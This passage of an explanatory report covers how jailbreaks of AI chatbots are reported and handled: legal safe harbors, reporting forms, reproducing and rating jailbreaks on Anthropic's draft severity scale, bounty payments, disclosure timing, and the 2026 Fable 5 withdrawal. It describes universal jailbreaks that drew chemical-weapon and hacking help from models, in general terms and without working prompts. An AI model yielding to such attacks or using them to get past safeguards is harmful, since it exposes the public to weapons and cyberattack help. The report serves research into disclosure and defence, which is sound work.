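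Every three years, the Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201. In October 2024, it rejected one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, including biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, then the head of the office, attributed the harm that researchers described to companies' control of their platforms, not to section 1201. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said that the decision was not a judgment on the research. NTIA, a federal agency that the office must consult, had supported the researchers.

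If Perlmutter was right, section 1201 was not the main thing holding researchers back and an exemption would not have restored any suspended accounts, so the refusal is less damaging than it sounds. But her reasoning doesn't bind a court, and a company could still bring a claim under section 1201. The law firm Finnegan notes that the exemptions granted in that round last until October 28, 2027, so researchers can ask again before then.

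Lawsuits seem to be a smaller practical risk than bans. Longpre and colleagues cited cases in which people had used these laws against conventional security researchers, but their example from generative AI was a dispute between two large companies. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI argued in its defense that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain evidence. Still, the case shows that an AI developer is willing to describe unwelcome testing as hacking.

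### The safe-harbor proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, contains four promises to anyone who does good-faith research and follows the published disclosure rules:

- The company will not bring a claim under the DMCA for circumventing its protections.
- It will treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws.
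- It will waive terms of service that would otherwise prohibit the research.
- If someone else sues the researcher, it will make known that she acted in good faith.

In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would keep details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law. Protection would depend on the tester's conduct rather than credentials, so a student would get the same protection as a professor. The company would not be the sole judge of a tester's good faith.

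One objection is that attackers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered that someone who breaks the disclosure rules or the law could not rely on the promise afterwards, so it would not make them any safer. This is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can look at everything the person did. It is less convincing for account bans, because when monitoring flags someone asking about pathogens, the company has to act before it knows what they will do with the answers.

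The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, addresses those bans. Companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. They would offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account they restricted, and restore the accounts of people who had acted in good faith. They would also review applications for research access promptly and independently, and would not block research because its results might embarrass them. For biology, a company could protect accounts that a university had approved in advance and suspend any other account it flagged, pending an appeal. An attacker would gain little by claiming to be a researcher, but an honest tester who doesn't belong to an institution might lose access to her account for weeks.

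Neither commitment would prevent a criminal prosecution. Merely generating certain images is illegal in some places, whatever the purpose, and only a government can promise not to prosecute. Johnson of the Knight Institute noted that a 2025 proposal on flaw disclosure also called for safe harbors.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which turns part of this idea into standard terms that companies can adopt. HackerOne had offered a similar safe harbor for conventional security research since 2022. Companies that adopt the AI terms agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. They also agree to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work.

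HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, says the new AI terms cover testing of model behavior, unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. New programs get the older safe harbor by default, but a company must choose to enable the AI terms, and only its HackerOne account manager can later switch them off. The guide recommends that a company not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not withdraw protection afterwards from research that qualified. It says the two sides should look to established practice if they disagree, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

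HackerOne puts a badge on the pages of programs that adopt the terms, but neither its announcement nor its guide names an adopter. The announcement lists prominent customers, including Anthropic and the Defense Department, but they have not necessarily adopted the AI terms. Adoption of such terms can be slow. In May 2026, about four years after HackerOne introduced its older safe harbor, 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account (29%) displayed it, according to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a blog post whose underlying data are private.

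The protection has several gaps. It applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a test that involves another company's email service or model may still expose the tester to legal action by that company. A company can adopt the protection and still exclude its most dangerous model from the program. The promises in the announcement don't mention suspended accounts. An exemption from the terms of service would give a banned researcher a good argument for getting her account back, but HackerOne does not describe an appeals process. Like any private promise, the protection doesn't bind prosecutors.

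### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives stronger protection to fewer people. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to giving an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their models. This should include the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer). A company does not have to give this access for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer.

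Signatories must publish criteria for choosing evaluators, and may set stricter ones for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. This is a sensible compromise between open and vetted entry because it allows the strictest vetting where a dishonest tester could do the most harm. Signatories may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing the results. "Technical" retaliation would presumably include closing an account. The promise holds only if evaluators

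- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- do not deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law;
- do not deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. Longer delays are allowed in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A universal jailbreak for biology could easily qualify for that exception, so the time limit may be weakest for the findings that this kind of testing is meant to produce.

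The code lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels as examples of how a company might monitor a released model, but doesn't require either. Its ban on retaliation protects external evaluators, but not every customer who finds a jailbreak. Companies can also choose not to sign the code. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu says they may show compliance with the EU's AI law in other ways, and that enforcement of the rules behind the code was due to start on August 2, 2026.

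### The virologist with and without a safe harbor

The virologist in the earlier example reported her jailbreak to a company with a safe harbor. She might instead have found it in a chatbot whose developer offered no safe harbor, or in one whose developer had adopted HackerOne's AI terms and listed the chatbot as in scope. The table assumes American law.

| Event | No safe harbor | HackerOne's AI terms |
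|---|---|---|
| She uses her jailbreak on ten blocked questions | The company can ban her and might sue, with uncertain prospects | The company has authorized the test and agreed not to sue |
| Monitoring suspends her account before she can report | She may have no way to appeal | She has a good case for getting it back, but no stated right to an appeal |
| She tries the jailbreak on a competitor's chatbot | The competitor can ban or sue her too | The same, unless the competitor has also adopted the terms |
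| A prosecutor asks about the pathogen answers | She can point to the 2022 policy, which may not fit her research | The same, but the company has said that it authorized her |
| She demands money before revealing the jailbreak | This looks like extortion | She loses the protection |

If she applied to a private bounty like OpenAI's after finding the jailbreak, describing it would show that she had the right skills but also that she had tested without permission. If she left it out, the company might reject her as a virologist with no record in red teaming. A program could avoid this by promising not to penalize applicants for good-faith testing that they disclose.

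A tester may need protection for her account more than protection from lawsuits. Suppose she has a 10% chance of losing an account that is worth $5,000 to her work, and a one in 1,000 chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $200,000. Her expected loss is $500 from a ban and $200 from a lawsuit. A promise not to sue removes only the $200, although she may fear a ruinous lawsuit much more than that figure suggests. To remove the other $500, the developer would have to protect her account as well.

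The developer in the original example also warned two competitors about the weakness. If it had named the virologist and she had tried her jailbreak on their chatbots, the competitors might have banned or sued her. GitHub's safe harbor for research on software flaws has a useful rule for this. GitHub shares a researcher's name with a third party only with her written permission. It may pass on the substance of her report without identifying her, but only after notifying her and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action against her.

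## Receiving a report and rating how serious it is

After the virologist submits her jailbreak, the developer has to acknowledge the report, reproduce the attack, check whether it is new, rate how serious it is, send it to people who can act on it, and pay her. If an engineer can't reproduce the attack, nobody will rate it, and the virologist may get nothing for a genuine finding.

### Acknowledging the report

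Acknowledging a report takes almost no effort, yet some finders never hear back from a person. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Barton-Cooper, an experienced tester of safeguards, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025. He included screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on making a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting buttons in Google's products and found no acknowledgment and no way to describe a method instead of a single bad answer.

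Companies may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Having too few staff to read reports would explain xAI's silence equally well. A finder who hears nothing doesn't know whether to wait, write again or publish. A useful acknowledgment gives her a case number, a person to contact and a date by which she will hear more. It also records when she reported, which matters if someone else reports the same attack.

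### Reproducing the attack

An engineer who follows the steps in a good software report will usually see the same fault every time. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak may work on one try and fail on the next. Suppose it works with probability *p* on each independent try. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the engineer needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

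tries, rounded up. That comes to five tries for a jailbreak that works half the time, 29 for one that works 10% of the time and 299 for one that works 1% of the time. An engineer who gives up on a 10% jailbreak after five failures will wrongly dismiss it 59% of the time. Finders should therefore report how often they tried as well as how often they succeeded.

The model may also have changed since the finder tested it. A company can retrain a classifier without telling its users or renaming the product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through the company's website or another firm's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the finder to mention the rest in a general description.

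Reports can become outdated quickly, judging by figures from 0DIN. It counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. If all three counts came from the same collection, a jailbreak that worked on Opus 4.7 had a 70% chance of working on Opus 4.8 and an 8% chance of working on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. The developer should keep recent versions available for checking reports, so that a finder doesn't lose her reward because a new model was released while her report was in the queue. It should also try old jailbreaks on every new model before release.

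Two reviewers can read the same answer and disagree about whether the jailbreak succeeded. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fundamental and unresolved problem. Its method divides a harmful question into weighted parts, scores the answer to each part and combines the scores. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes automated tests for particular forbidden subjects, and a jailbreak must score at least 70% to be accepted for 0DIN's bounty. Researchers can run the tests before they submit, which saves time for them and for 0DIN. But testers can exploit an automated score, as they did in Anthropic's first contest, so a biologist still has to read the answers that pass.

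The evidence can be dangerous too. The virologist's two useful answers would help anyone who broke into the company's inbox. Instead of emailing them, she can send message identifiers, which let the company retrieve the exchange from its own logs. This won't work if she ran an open-weight model on her own computer, because only she has a record. Possessing or submitting sexual images of children, real or synthetic, may be a crime, even as evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems offer guidance on such cases, although Google directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

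### The FLARE-AI form

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source online form, to collect the missing details without exhausting the finder. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form refers anyone who answers yes to the last question to the appropriate authorities and does not let them submit the material. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Finders must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30 if they have more to report.

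The finder can then download the report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read, or choose which developers, security agencies and incident databases receive it. By default the system keeps no copy, so it doesn't create a central store of unrepaired flaws, which would be an obvious target for thieves.

The design was based on the survey of 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let finders remain anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Only Google and CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates repairs of software flaws, asked on their forms whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they needed this information to set priorities, since a jailbreak that is already online needs a prompt response.

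Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the designers made changes. These sessions are good evidence that people can complete the form, but not that it brings in more reports or speeds up repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research.

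Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, announced the public demonstration of FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026. They estimated that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations through existing forms could take a day or more. At launch, however, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Companies' rules may also still require separate reports. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several companies' services to report it to each company separately.

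### Checking for duplicates

Wording is a poor guide to whether two jailbreaks are the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If a developer paid separately for each combination, one person with a script could collect hundreds of rewards.

A better way to test whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness is to retrain the developer's classifier on one and then try the other. If the retrained classifier blocks both, they probably do, but if the second still works, its finder has shown the company something new. The finder of the second jailbreak has to wait for this repair, so the developer could pay her part of the reward in the meantime. If the developer rejects her report because its staff already knew of the attack, it should show her a dated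 record of this, since she can't otherwise check the claim.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Finders and companies often dispute ratings. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and companies contest the severity of even its findings. A company that wants to advertise how well its model withstood testing has a reason to rate jailbreaks low. A finder also can't easily argue with a rating when the rubric is secret. In its biology bounty, for example, Anthropic uses an internal rubric and decides at its sole discretion what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information.

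In the summer of 2026, after a disputed jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a public standard for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners developing the standard. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes.

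| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools or weaker models can do the same thing | The model works at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
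| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder has kept it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on expertise in hacking and ease of weaponization depends on skill with chatbots, so a jailbreak might be easy for anyone to use but produce nothing that would help a professional hacker. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain because the attacker needs an expert to pick out the good ones.

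If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores and looks up the level for the total. The reviewer can raise that level but never lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if an attacker could combine it with other unfixed findings.

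The rating also depends on the date. One of Anthropic's examples is a model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, a jailbreak that unlocked this discovery would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add nothing. Rating by date makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it could be unfair to finders. If a competitor releases an equally capable model while a report is in the queue, the report's rating falls. A program that pays by severity should use the rating for the day the report arrived.

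A jailbreak can also defeat the classifiers but do little damage, if it unlocks only low-risk requests. Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers strict enough to block many of these requests, such as scanning public systems, to reduce the number of dangerous ones that get through.

### Two reports scored

The table scores two invented reports. The first describes a trick from a public forum that gets a model to find one old flaw in a website program, which free scanners already detect. The second comes from a tester who spent four months on a jailbreak and has told only the developer. The jailbreak gets the model to give expert-level help in attacking many kinds of software. It works on the first try, so a short script could use it against thousands of targets. Capability gain has a maximum score of 4, and the table uses the same maximum for the other axes, which is an assumption.

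| Axis | Forum trick | Private jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | 0 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Total | Scoring stops at the first zero | 12 |
| Level | CJS-0 | High or critical |

The forum trick resembles a jailbreak that Anthropic rated CJS-0, whose output came from common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). If the private jailbreak leaked, its total would rise to 16, and it would closely resemble Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak, a publicly shared prompt that works across many offensive tasks. The developer therefore has to rate a finding again if it becomes public.

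Adding the scores can produce odd results. If the forum trick helped attackers very slightly, it would score 1 for capability gain and 9 in total. A secret jailbreak that gave experts major help with a narrow task, but took great skill to use, might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 6. Addition makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by the same amount. But if each point tripled the risk, the forum trick would be 27 times as dangerous as the secret jailbreak, which is hard to believe. Anthropic's reviewers could raise the secret jailbreak's rating, but they couldn't lower the forum trick's.

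### Criticism and adoption

Anthropic modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes organizations made with CVSS. For years, US agencies used its scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with one that considers such circumstances.

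A jailbreak rating has the same limitation. The same jailbreak does far more damage to a company whose agent can change its production systems than to one that uses the model to answer customers' questions. A developer can't know all its customers' circumstances, so each customer would have to adjust the rating for itself. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most didn't adjust their CVSS scores.

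Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale controlled by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer to move the work to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, so he is not neutral, but the objection is sound because the rule against lowering a rating limits Anthropic only after its own staff have scored the four axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, recommend letting finders appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

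The security researcher Chema Alonso was more enthusiastic about the scale. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, he pointed out that many papers test a jailbreak only against standard lists of forbidden prompts. He expects the scale to make it easier to understand what a jailbreak would do in practice.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that two US government agencies take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. They would use four axes: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, the number of people who can get or reproduce it, and depth. Depth measures whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, although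 a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less useful for a long attack. Government reviewers would have no product to protect, but they would depend on companies for access to the models and their logs.

There is little sign so far that anyone beyond Anthropic has adopted the CJS scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped develop it, but that doesn't commit them to rating their own models with it. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling on other developers to join the work. Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft, and neither the scale nor the CNAS proposal appears to have become official policy.

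### Routing and payment

A rating is useful only if it changes what people do. The virologist's report should go to the engineers who train the classifiers and to the staff who monitor accounts, who can search the logs for anyone else who has used her jailbreak. If they find that someone else got the same answers last month, the company has an incident to investigate as well as a flaw to fix. If the rating is serious enough, the report should also go to the executives who can restrict the model to verified users or withdraw it.

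Payment comes last and depends on every earlier step. In its security bounty, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. This is reasonable if staff first ask for the missing detail, but harsh if they close the report without asking.

Along with the CJS scale, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without applying or signing an NDA. Alonso called the program a bug bounty, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as uncompensated. The tester in the invented example would therefore earn nothing for four months of work on a jailbreak that might be critical. By comparison, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. Open entry and freedom to publish will attract people who want recognition, but specialists who need the income have little reason to take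 part.

If Anthropic later starts paying for cyber jailbreaks, it shouldn't set rewards by CJS level. A jailbreak scores higher on discoverability when it is public, so a finder could increase her reward by leaking it. Basing rewards on the other three axes would remove that incentive.

### AI-generated reports

This work depends on staff having time to read the reports. GitHub announced in July 2026 that it was restructuring its bounty because of a growing queue, which included low-effort and AI-generated submissions. It had already asked researchers to include a working demonstration. GitHub told them that one well-researched finding was worth more than ten speculative ones.

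GitHub cut its public bug bounties by at least half at every severity level for reports filed from July 27, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It had paid $20,000 to more than $30,000 for critical flaws. Researchers can still earn that much in the new VIP program if they have found enough flaws to qualify.

| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify |
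|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub began to require a minimum HackerOne "signal", a score that reflects a researcher's track record. Researchers below the minimum can submit up to four reports while they build a track record. The limit stops newcomers from sending hundreds of guesses but still lets them report a genuine finding.

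The lower public rewards are harder to justify as a way to filter out weak reports. Someone who has an AI tool write a report in five minutes may be happy with a small chance of $250, while a newcomer who finds a critical flaw gets at least $20,000 less than a veteran would. Lower public rewards may suit GitHub, which can expect its best researchers to come back. They would suit a jailbreak program less well, because someone like the virologist may only ever make one important discovery.

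Filtering reports can save staff a lot of time. Suppose a program receives 10 genuine reports and 190 worthless ones a month, and each takes an hour to check, so staff spend 20 hours per genuine finding. If a filter removes 90% of the worthless reports and one of the genuine ones, staff have 28 reports to check and spend about three hours per finding. But the lost report might have been the most important of the ten. A developer could look for such mistakes by reading a random sample of the rejected reports.

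The open-source project curl ended its bounty, which removed the financial incentive to submit guesses. People who want credit for a discovery still have a reason to submit them, and careful researchers are no longer paid for their work. Ending a bounty may still be worthwhile for a small project whose maintainers have little time to check reports, but a large AI developer can afford to hire more reviewers instead.

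Entry deposits discourage guessing while keeping rewards in place. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and each report requires a $20 deposit, refunded if the report is valid. Someone whose reports have a 1% chance of being valid would lose an average of $9.80 per report, rather than gain $10 without the deposit. A careful researcher with a 50% chance would still gain an average of $490. There are no good figures on how many worthless reports deposits have prevented in real programs, or how many honest people they have deterred. GitHub also couldn't yet know the effect of its new filters when it announced them.

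Developers that run their own models can guard against invented jailbreaks more easily by requiring message identifiers, as Anthropic has done with its testers. Software can use the identifiers to check that the conversation took place before anyone reads the report. This check won't reduce the number of genuine jailbreaks that people find with automated tools, and the developer still has to group those by the repair that blocks them.

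## Deciding who is told, and when

Once a developer has confirmed a jailbreak and rated it, someone has to decide who else to tell. The virologist's case was easy because the developer cooperated and agreed with her on when she could publish. If it had ignored her, she would have had to choose between keeping quiet and telling people who might misuse the information.

### How software disclosure works

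In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a software flaw privately and withholds the details while the vendor confirms it, fixes it and sends customers the update. Then the finder, the vendor or both publish an account of the flaw. Customers learn why they need the update, other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and the finder gets credit. The usual limit is 90 days from the report, after which the finder may publish even if the vendor has done nothing.

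The deadline gives the vendor a reason to act, since a company could otherwise keep an embarrassing flaw secret for years while its customers remained exposed. But some repairs take longer than the deadline allows. If a vendor needs 100 days and the finder publishes on day 90, attackers have ten days to exploit the flaw before customers can fix it.

Some companies set no fixed date for disclosure. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organizations' software. OpenAI reports them privately and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable or fails to act with appropriate diligence, or if publication is essential to protect users or the public interest. It may also inform security agencies.

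These exceptions would also be useful to someone who finds a jailbreak. But testers in the first round of OpenAI's biology bounty signed an NDA, so they gave up much of the freedom that OpenAI keeps.

### Why a deadline fits AI badly

A disclosure deadline works best when there is a date after which publication does little harm. For ordinary software, that date comes when most customers have installed the fix. It could come sooner for a chatbot, because a company that retrains its classifier protects every user at once. However, the new classifier may block the reported jailbreak but miss a close variant, and publishing the original would then help attackers find the variant. CNAS argues that every model is vulnerable in principle, because training can only approximate the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. An open-weight model may never have a safe date, because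 the developer can't recall it.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* explains that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. Suppose a jailbreak works on five companies' models, and each company has an independent 80% chance of blocking it within 90 days. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so publishing after 90 days would leave at least one model exposed about two times in three. But if the finder has to wait for every company, one careless developer can delay publication indefinitely.

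Publishing a jailbreak also does less good than publishing a software flaw. People who run a flawed program can install an update or switch it off. A biology jailbreak endangers people who may never have used the chatbot, and they can't protect themselves by reading about it.

Yet secrecy doesn't last, because attackers can discover a jailbreak on their own. If they have a 10% chance each month of finding an unrepaired jailbreak, they have a 27% chance of finding it within three months and a 72% chance within a year. Secrecy gives the developer time to repair the jailbreak, but it is a poor substitute for repairing it.

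The finder can avoid part of this conflict by withholding the wording of the jailbreak and the dangerous answers when she publishes. She can still reveal that a safeguard failed, what kind of help the model gave, how serious experts considered it and how long the company took to respond. Publishing these facts puts pressure on a slow company without giving attackers a working method. But readers can't check her claim, so she needs a trusted third party to reproduce the jailbreak and vouch for it.

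A similar division would improve the EU's code of practice. Its exception for findings too risky to publish on time could cover only the method, so the public would still learn of the failure on schedule.

### Developers, governments and the public

The developer needs the full report to fix the safeguard, but it has the strongest motive to call the problem minor. Other recipients can compensate for this, but each creates a further risk.

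| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Repair the safeguard and search for misuse | The full report | It ignores the report or plays it down |
| Other developers | Test and repair their own models | The method, without the dangerous answers | Someone leaks the method |
| A government | Test several models, warn others and restrict access | The evidence and a secure way to reproduce it | Officials overreact, or keep the method for their own use |
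| The public | Judge the company and press for a repair | The fact of the failure, its severity and the response | Attackers copy any published method |

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking the method, the risk of a leak is about 10% with five recipients and 87% with 100. So it makes sense to send the method only to those who can use it to fix the problem, and to send everyone else a warning without details. A government can be the best recipient if it can test rival companies' models impartially. But if it usually responds by shutting products down, companies will hesitate to tell it about their failures.

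### The proposal for a coordination center

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) quotes Shayne Longpre, a lead author of the reporting proposals, on how people usually handle the AI flaws they find. They either email the developer privately and see no result or shame the company on social media, and neither guarantees that the flaw will be fixed.

Longpre and 33 coauthors proposed an alternative in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They came from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, several universities and the bounty companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd. As Longpre and Appel summarize it, the plan begins with a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies the flaw violates. If the flaw is that the system gives bad answers, the finder should also measure how often they occur. Developers would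 run dedicated reporting programs, protect researchers who follow the rules, and let them report anonymously while staying in contact about the repair.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the organizations it affects. These might include the company that trained the model, the suppliers of its data, websites that host copies, companies that build products on it, and government agencies. The public would hear about a flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of that delay and handle requests to extend it.

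This would solve two problems that the virologist can't solve alone. She doesn't know which products use a vulnerable model, because companies often don't tell the public which models they build into their products. She also can't judge whether a company that asks for another month needs it. A center that handled many reports could compare companies' repair times and grant extensions only to those making progress.

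The plan leaves difficult questions open. A center would have to guard any working jailbreaks it stored, but if it kept only summaries, it couldn't check whether a repair worked. It would also need experts in biology and hacking to decide which flaws are sensitive. A developer could ignore the publication date the center set unless companies agreed to follow its decisions or a law required them to.

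In April 2025, the team was planning a prototype website for reports and discussing a pilot of the center with partners. The FLARE-AI form now does some of the routing planned for the center, but no central staff decide the publication date.

### Fable 5 from launch to return

In June 2026, word of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 reached senior US officials within three days of the model's release, and there was no agreed procedure for handling it. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. It had declined contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the administration had designated it a supply chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report of a second dispute, over access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations for access,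 and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that send risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying the company had notified the government of the launch several times and the government had not objected.

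That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information useful in a cyberattack. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure requires. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Sources familiar with Amazon said Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all companies' leading models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

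An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls that required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide by about 10 p.m.

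Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. In a US official's account of what followed, reported in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company wanted to show it had already resolved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, found its changes inadequate and asked for more.

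On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, which *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after almost 19 days. Anthropic said a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also wrongly flagged ordinary coding requests more often.

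### The administration's account

White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes Sacks as saying the administration then acted "reluctantly". He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

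NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, drawing on Politico's reporting, describes roughly 24 hours of attempts to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. A senior official called the controls "a last resort". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

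An administration official told Axios that the government singled out one company because other models did not exceed Mythos's level of capability, so it did not regard them as national security threats. In this view, the main concern was how powerful the model behind the safeguards was.

### Anthropic's account

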